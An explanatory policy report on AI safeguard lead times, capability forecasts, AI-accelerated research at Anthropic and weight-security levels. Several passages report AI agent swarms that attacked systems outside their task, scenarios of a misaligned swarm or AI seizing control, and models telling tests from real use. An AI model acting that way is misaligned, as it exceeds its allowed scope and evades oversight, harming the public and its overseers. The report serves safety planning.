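# Can AI safety measures be deployed before dangerous capabilities arrive? Lead times, minimum sets of safeguards and emergency plans

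## What would it mean for AI safety measures to be ready in time?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models have quickly gained abilities, some of which could help people build weapons or break into computer networks. More capable systems might one day act outside human control. AI companies and governments have a range of measures against these outcomes. A few take days to put in place, while others take years because they need new research, buildings or laws. The measures will be ready in time if they are working before the dangerous abilities arrive, but nobody knows either date with much precision.

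Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), a set of policy proposals, opens with the judgement that AI is moving faster than "our collective ability to keep the public safe". Testing that claim requires defining "in time" and, before that, a few other terms.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines the term by computing power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computational operations, counting any later training that adapts the model.

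A safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal measure that lowers the chance or the harm of an AI disaster. One example is a chatbot filter that blocks questions about making a biological weapon.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. A thief who copied a chatbot's weights could run it on private machines with no filter and retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse.

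A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards should apply. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the point where a model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This example appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

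In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a set threshold. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Real policies are looser and vary a good deal. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development.

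### The timing condition

Suppose that evidence of the need for some safeguard first appears today. Someone has to notice it, which takes *n* months. Someone with authority has to decide to act, which takes another *d* months. Then comes the lead time, *L*, which runs from the decision until the safeguard works. If the danger is *T* months away, the safeguard is in time when

*n* + *d* + *L* < *T*.

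Work can start only after noticing and deciding are finished. Subtracting *L* from both sides gives *n* + *d* < *T* − *L*, so work must start no later than the date of the danger minus the lead time. For example, if the danger arrives on 1 January 2029 and the safeguard has a lead time of 24 months, work must start by 1 January 2027. If the decision takes three months, decision-makers must have the proposal by 1 October 2026. If noticing takes another three months, the evidence must exist by 1 July 2026.

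All of these delays have real counterparts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also observed that decisions can lag behind the technology, since major legislation typically takes years while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example of a lead time that was shorter than planned. The company set itself the goal in February 2026 of building an in-house method for finding holes in its weapons filters, and finished in October, nearly three months early.

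Agreeing on a threshold in advance speeds up decisions because the debate over where to set it has already happened. Two models from April 2026 illustrate this. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a demanding cyberattack exercise in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High", added safeguards to its release and launched an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in six of ten attempts when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it, but this triggered no requirements under Anthropic's written policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore had to choose any precautions for that model without a threshold to guide it.

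The value of *T* also depends on the safeguard. A filter on a public chatbot has to work by the day of release, but protection for the weights has to work as soon as the dangerous model exists, which may be months earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, similarly argues that a model that can help design pathogens is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. For roughly this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a second, higher threshold, "Critical", at which a model needs safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release.

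An if-then commitment that takes effect only when the dangerous ability appears will be late by the safeguard's whole lead time, unless the safeguard is already in place or the developer waits for it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper allows for waiting, and also for a buffer, meaning that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest the ability is near. However, the buffer is set in test scores rather than in the months needed to prepare the safeguard. A gap in scores that took a year to close in 2024 might take a few weeks when progress is faster, so the same buffer would give developers less time.

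Acting early has drawbacks too, which the inequality leaves out, so a safeguard can meet the timing condition and still be the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Sarma and colleagues add that badly designed early rules can favour large incumbents over start-ups and hold back defensive uses of AI.

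The worry that technology outruns the rules and protections around it is older than AI, and so is the arithmetic for checking whether protections will be ready in time. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that the world must replace its current encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, since such a machine would break it. Systems that have to keep secrets for a long time need new encryption even sooner, because an eavesdropper can store messages now and decrypt them later. Stolen model weights pose a similar problem, because improving security later does not protect a copy that has already been taken.

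### A worked example

In practice, the date the danger will arrive is a guess with a wide range, though the discussion so far has treated it as known. The useful measure is therefore the probability that the safeguard will be ready first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous capability has a 50% chance of arriving within 18 months, and that its chance of arriving in any given month, if it has not arrived already, is constant. That monthly chance is about 3.8%. The chance that the capability has still not arrived halves every 18 months, so after *t* months it is 2^(−*t*/18). A safeguard that takes 24 months, with work starting today, is ready first with probability 2^(−24/18), or about 40%. If preparation has already cut the remaining lead time to 6 months, the probability is 2^(−6/18), or about 79%.

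Delays in noticing the need for a safeguard and deciding to build it lower the chance that it will be ready before the dangerous capability arrives. If noticing and deciding each add three months, the chance falls from 40% to 31% for a safeguard that takes 24 months to build, and from 79% to 63% for one that takes 6 months. A developer that wanted a 90% chance of being ready first would have to notice, decide and build in less than three months altogether. A developer that plans to be ready by the capability's median arrival date has an even chance of being late.

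The example assumes a constant monthly chance to keep the arithmetic simple. If the chance rose each month and the median stayed at 18 months, the short lead time would generally look better than it does here and the long one worse. The example also treats the danger's arrival as a single event, whereas an ability may appear first at one company and reach others later.

### When models change faster than safeguards

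The timing condition concerns one safeguard and one danger. Developers, however, release new models and new tools again and again, and each change may call for a fresh response. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express this recurring problem as a comparison of two intervals:

τ(capability) < τ(response).

The left side is the typical time between important changes to the AI systems in use. The right side is the time it takes to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. If a company makes an important change every two months and needs five months to respond to each, two or three changes will be in use without an adequate response at any moment.

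Sienicki and Sienicki caution that safeguards are not necessarily inadequate just because they lag behind changes to a system. Existing limits may already cover the new behaviour. For example, an AI system that can read a database but has no permission to alter it still cannot directly alter it after an upgrade. The developer may also hold back the change until the response is ready. Safeguards that keep pace with changes don't prove safety either, since a system that never changes can have poor safeguards from the start. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the lag a concern when consequential changes repeatedly go into use before anyone can assess or constrain their effects, which can be established only by examining the company's actual practice.

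This is a fair warning, but both exceptions have limits. Old restrictions cover new behaviour only if someone set them with a margin to spare, and a new ability may be one that nobody had in mind. Holding back a release protects the public from what customers might do with a model, but it does much less to prevent theft of the weights or accidents while the company uses the model internally. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, as Bengio and colleagues note.

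### Three answers to a shortfall

When the timing condition fails, one can deploy a smaller set of safeguards sooner, delay the dangerous capability, or prepare safeguards so that they can be activated quickly. The table applies each option to the invented example.

| Approach | Months until the safeguard works | Median months until the danger | Chance of being ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the whole safeguard, starting today | 24 | 18 | 40% |
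| Build a smaller version with a 9-month lead time | 9 | 18 | 71% |
| Slow development so that the median doubles | 24 | 36 | 63% |
| Activate a safeguard after earlier preparation | 6 | 18 | 79% |

The ranking means nothing, since other invented inputs would reverse it. What the table leaves out is more interesting.

A full set of safeguards is ready only when its slowest safeguard is, so dropping the slowest ones brings the date forward, sometimes by years. Sarma and colleagues lean towards this approach for the shortest forecasts, under which many of the preparations they recommend might not mature in time. They advise starting immediately and prioritizing actions that are quick to carry out. The 71% in the table is only the chance that the smaller set is ready, and that set may still be inadequate. For example, a developer could have a good filter ready early but protect the weights poorly,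 and the filter would not stop anyone who had stolen the model.

Safety measures are also more likely to be ready in time if dangerous capabilities arrive later, which is the aim of pacing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for pacing in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Extra time helps most when the remaining work is well understood, such as building a secure data centre, because a six-month delay then allows for six months of construction. Its value is harder to estimate when the remaining work is research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a mathematical model of pacing around this problem. In the model, extra time has value only if safety research turns it into protection, and a regulator has to write the rules before learning how productive that research will be.

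Preparing for fast activation means doing the slow parts in advance, so that only the quick parts remain when the need becomes clear. Microsoft's call for "response readiness when safeguards fail" is related. The 79% in the table somewhat overstates the benefit of this approach, because it is measured from the day the preparation is finished. If the preparation took 18 months, there was a 50% chance that the danger would arrive during it, so the overall chance of being ready in time is half of 79%, the same 40% as before. Preparation helps when people are willing to begin it before they would order the full safeguard. This is plausible, since a plan and some idle equipment are usually less of a burden than a restriction in force.

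Someone must also decide to use a prepared safeguard. Sarma and colleagues favour contingency plans with clear triggers for reassessment, but they doubt that "trip wires" can set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their significance once they are reached. In the timing condition, preparation shortens *L* but may not shorten *d*.

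## How soon could dangerous capabilities arrive, and how soon would they spread?

The time left depends on the danger. AI agents have already carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, while a biological weapon made by a novice with AI help is still a forecast. For each danger, it matters both when some model first has the ability, probably inside a single company, and when almost anyone can get it.

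### What models can already do

Cyberattack is the dangerous capability that is furthest along. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete a demanding attack exercise by April 2026. In a later real case, the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, though the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay gives no probability for this scenario. The scenario also depends on agents becoming more capable without becoming better behaved, which is partly up to their developers.

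The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons, which does not show that the models would. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the work of building a virus. About 5% of those with chatbots completed the core tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and models have improved much since then, so the trial mainly shows how much of the difficulty lies in hands-on work. Reliable help from start to finish is still a forecast, as is the design of a new pathogen that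 spreads among people.

Automated AI research matters mostly because it could bring the other dates forward. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). This extrapolation may mislead, since the last tasks to be automated could be the hardest. But planners may not need to wait for full automation, as Sarma and colleagues suggest that the assumptions behind longer forecasts need revising once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

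Loss of control, meaning a situation that people could reverse only at great cost or not at all, has not happened. Although the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted outside their instructions, and Amodei acknowledged milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, no AI system has yet shown that it could keep people from stopping it. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027.

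### How fast are Anthropic's models improving?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. Its assessors worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with a combined effort of roughly two and a half full-time posts. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

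The published part of the case rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

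METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR took no payment for the work and has a reputation to protect, so its judgement deserves some weight, but it cautions that much of the redacted evidence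 had several plausible interpretations. The qualifier "well-specified tasks" also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an earlier analysis of public data, found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. Suppose that compute used to provide a fraction *s* of progress. For progress to double, algorithms must then improve faster by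 a factor of

(2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*),

which is 2.5 if *s* is a third and 3 if it is a half. Cotra works with a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is unchanged, effective labour has to rise by the square of that factor, so by 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put the speed-up at about 12.

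The agreement between those two numbers is encouraging, though staff may overrate their tools. Cotra takes the result as a sign that progress could compound very quickly, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic shows how much limited computing power can slow progress. With *s* at a half, doubling the pace takes 9 times the labour and quadrupling it takes 49 times, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Much of the disagreement among the forecasters is about whether AI can deliver gains on that scale. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

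Anthropic has a capability threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that it applies when the company observes, or expects, two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in a single year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. These judgements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic did not disclose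 which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Developers who act on a forecast can avoid the delay in noticing a danger. Faster research shows up in benchmark scores only after it has produced a model, and in early November Anthropic admitted that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. If they had, almost four months passed before Anthropic declared it.

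### What the forecasts measure

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates within a week of METR's assessment. The revision appears in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Two leaders of Google DeepMind also gave dates that autumn, Demis Hassabis in October (reported by The Free Press Journal) and Shane Legg in November (reported by Digg). The Forecasting Research Institute had polled experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The oldest figures below come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss.

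| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
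| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes this century |
| 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Differing definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts. The researchers in the 2023 survey put full automation of labour 69 years after machines that outperform humans at every task, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Requiring AI to master *every* occupation also pushes a date back, because the date then depends on the last occupation it masters. But definitions cannot explain all of the spread. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a sizeable chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028, which would meet the Forecasting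 Research Institute's milestone about twenty years before its panel's median dates. The panel answered before METR published, and may answer differently now.

The dates in the table are for general milestones, not for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model could help a hacker do disastrous damage while still doing mediocre legal work, so these milestones may come well after the first serious danger. They are more useful for judging when AI systems might outmatch the people overseeing them. For the last stage, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses 1.5 years as the time from fully automated coding to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, if companies go at full speed. That figure was chosen "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain, so it would be unwise to build a schedule on it.

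The forecasts for 2027 are also less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when superhuman AI researchers will arrive. Extrapolating the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027, extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's findings, gave February 2027. But they name METR's assessment as the biggest single influence on their new dates, so if METR overestimated the acceleration, many of these forecasts are too early for the same reason. Mowshowitz, using much the same evidence, puts the chance of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

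The forecasters' record suggests that forecasts can be too fast or too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. But *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. METR's figures then implied an acceleration due to AI of about 1.7 times. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Cotra's January 2026 forecast also came to look too low. Its median was that by the end of the year the best model would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by early March METR's estimate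 for a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours because the test had too few hard tasks left.

Disagreements this large change which safeguards look feasible. A safeguard with a lead time of 24 months, ordered in December 2026, would be ready in December 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding as November 2027, in which case the safeguard would probably come too late. Lifland's median is January 2030, which would leave about a year to spare. The two are close colleagues using the same model, and Lifland's own 80% range is far wider than the gap between their medians, running from June 2027 to October 2070.

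### How soon others catch up

The first model with a dangerous ability usually belongs to one company, which can filter the model's answers and monitor how customers use it. That control weakens as rivals reach the same level, and it largely disappears when someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, since anyone can download the weights. Users can then run the model without filters, and the publisher cannot recall the copies.

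Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a capability spends heavily, but later developers reach it at a fraction of the cost, so trying to keep it rare permanently is likely to fail. Toner proposes treating a capability's appearance at the frontier as advance warning, and using the remaining time to build defences that work no matter who has the model. For example, software companies could fix the flaws that such a model can find, and firms that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully.

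If the buffer lasts *B* months and the first appearance is what alerts people, such a defence is ready in time when

*n* + *d* + *L* < *B*,

where *n*, *d* and *L* are again the months needed to notice, to decide and to put the safeguard in place. With a buffer of six months, a month to notice and two to decide, only defences that take less than three months will make it. Anything slower has to begin before the frontier model exists. The buffer does nothing for safeguards that must protect the first model itself, such as security for its weights.

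The buffer before capabilities spread currently lasts some months. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Earlier that year it found that top performance reached models small enough for consumer hardware within a year. The leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind at the end of 2026. These figures come from general benchmarks, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. For example, a rival model with a similar average score may lack the specialised training that makes a model good at hacking.

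The public may also get less warning than the full buffer, because developers use models internally before they release them. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months, competitors spend those months catching up while outsiders do not yet know what the model can do. The lag measured in 2025 is also a poor guide to the lag in 2027. Theft could eliminate it. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe its weights. Automated research might instead lengthen the lag, since a leader whose models speed up its research could move further ahead of companies without such models.

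### Does slow adoption leave more time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, and argue that each step has its own limits on speed. Hospitals and banks have to test a system, work out who is liable for its mistakes and retrain their staff, and they move more slowly when the use is more dangerous. Factories similarly gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. On this view, a leap in benchmark scores is a poor guide to how soon society will feel the effects, and there will be time to correct mistakes.

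This argument is persuasive about unemployment or the reorganisation of medicine, but much weaker for dangers that need only one capable user or one internal model. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network does not have to wait for the hospital to adopt AI. A misaligned model could sabotage research at the company that built it before the model had any customers. AI companies are also the fastest adopters of their own products, so automated research could advance faster than other uses of AI.

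Narayanan and Kapoor answer some of this by distinguishing a system's capability from its power to affect its surroundings. They add that attackers meet obstacles too, and that defenders can use the same AI. The trial with biology novices fits this view, since knowing what to do did not make people much better at doing it. Cyberattackers face fewer such obstacles because they can carry out every step on a computer. Slow adoption of AI across the economy can even increase the danger, for example if a hospital takes two years to adopt AI tools for defence and its attackers take a week.

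### Planning for the shorter dates

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments stop trying to settle on a date. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very serious. The same is true of AI arriving within a few years. Preparing for early arrival also tends to produce tools that help if AI arrives later, while a plan that assumes it arrives in 2035 may be useless if it arrives in 2027.

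Assuming the shorter dates does harm if they prove wrong. Delaying useful models postpones their benefits, and Amodei, who wants to slow down, also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Officials who prepared for 2027 and saw nothing happen might ignore the next warning. A less obvious harm is that safeguards with long lead times may not get started. Someone convinced that everything will be decided by the end of 2027 has little reason to begin a secure data centre that would open in 2030, or research that needs five years, and would regret not having done so if the danger came in 2032. Mowshowitz therefore rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later.

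In practice, quick measures and safeguards that take three years conflict less than they seem to. If the short forecasts are right, quick measures are needed now. If dangerous capabilities arrive in early 2030, work on the three-year safeguards also needs to start now. Only someone confident in dates like 2047 can safely put off both.

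## How long do safety measures take to put in place?

Lead times for AI safeguards range from a few days to more than five years. Few organisations publish them, so outsiders have to work them out from announcements, and the results depend on which event is counted as the start. Many of the figures below are too short because companies usually decide on a safeguard privately before they promise it publicly. The figures also leave out safeguards that were never put in place. For example, California's SB 53 took about a year to go from bill to law in force, but that doesn't count SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

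### Measures that take days or weeks

The quickest measures change who may use a model. A developer that already has a system of accounts and permissions doesn't have to invent or build anything, so it can block a customer, or keep a new model from most of its own staff, as soon as a manager decides to.

Anthropic took about a month to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Amodei promised them in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun work on those terms by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Three weeks later METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research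 and development at Anthropic.

The month is a little misleading, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year and had started the assessment on 12 August, before the promise. The quick change was mostly in what Anthropic allowed METR to do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. The embedded team sees far more, but Anthropic can still require redactions.

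Extending the arrangement to every frontier developer would take longer, because suitable evaluators are probably scarce and training more of them takes time. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong and who hold no shares in the company they assess.

### Measuring what a model can do

In the timing condition, *n* is the number of months it takes to notice a danger. Noticing often requires a study, which has its own lead time.

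In February, when Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, it reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, since a model may know a lot of biology without being much help in a laboratory. Anthropic also supported a long wet-lab trial, in which people carry out real experiments. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

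Automated tests can run overnight, but a laboratory trial takes longer because researchers have to recruit people, find them bench space and wait while they work. The trial with 153 novices described earlier tested models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in 2026. A null result like that goes out of date quickly, because a newer model may succeed where the older one failed. A positive result lasts longer, because there is little reason to expect a stronger model to help novices less than an older one did, unless its developer has added safeguards.

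Waiting for the result of such a trial can delay a safeguard by months. Anthropic took about 20 months to go from its first policy to using ASL-3, its safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. If a safeguard takes that long and the trial that might justify it takes nine months, a company that waits for the result will have the safeguard 29 months after the trial began. If it starts both at once, it will have the safeguard after 20 months but may find that it has built something it did not need.

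Anthropic chose the second course and added safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. This deals with the delay inside one company but does much less to persuade others. Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty gave it a weak case when it asked other companies and governments to act.

Outside assessments take a month or more. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Reviewing a company's written argument takes about as long. METR (2026) reviewed an 11 February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and published the review on 12 March. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of the wider February risk report, on the dangers of automated research.

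The gap was longer later in the year. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July, and METR published its verdict on the section about automated research on 5 November, 113 days after that date. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, so the delay did no obvious damage. But four days after METR published its verdict, Anthropic was already assessing a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

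Most of these reviews looked at models already in use. When a model is tested before release, the developer usually picks the launch date and the testers fit their work into the time left. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving some testers less than a week with a new model. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible for tests that a computer can mark, but it cannot be true of a laboratory trial. A week is also too short for testers to discover much they were not already looking for.

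### The five security levels

Protecting model weights from theft can take much longer than any of this, and how much longer depends on how capable the thief is. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
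|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Logins with a second factor, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, monitoring of insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, specialised hardware for every external connection |
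| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at each higher security level, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The layers are needed because attackers have many ways in. RAND counted 38, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of them. One requires only a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker remote control of a computer. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security can still have its model weights stolen if an engineer takes a bribe.

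The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state agencies. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that someone could plausibly claim would stop most operations by those agencies. It judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

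Companies do not publish their security levels, so the evidence consists of informed guesses. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, put most AI companies between SL2 and SL3 in a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. In another talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) thought most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. A 2026 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rated frontier companies at roughly SL3. If these guesses are right, the industry rose less than one level in over two years, even though the lower levels are easier to reach.

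RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next. But if a company needs to climb several levels within a few years, RAND advises it to identify the parts of the higher levels that take longest and start on them immediately.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has tried to identify those slow parts. It brings together security staff from frontier developers, data-centre companies and government. Lisa Thiergart, who gave the 2025 talk, is one of its leaders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft, version 0.1. It covers only requirements that take years to prepare, and a complete standard would add many others.

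The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years and up to $1 billion to spend on one operation, and access and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades. The main intended user is a company close to fully automating its AI research. Such a company's models might be worth more for building their successors than for serving customers, which would make them very attractive to steal.

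The draft's first measure is to do all work on protected models on an isolated network with no connection to the internet. The network may join several sites, but only through encrypted links. Each link has at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

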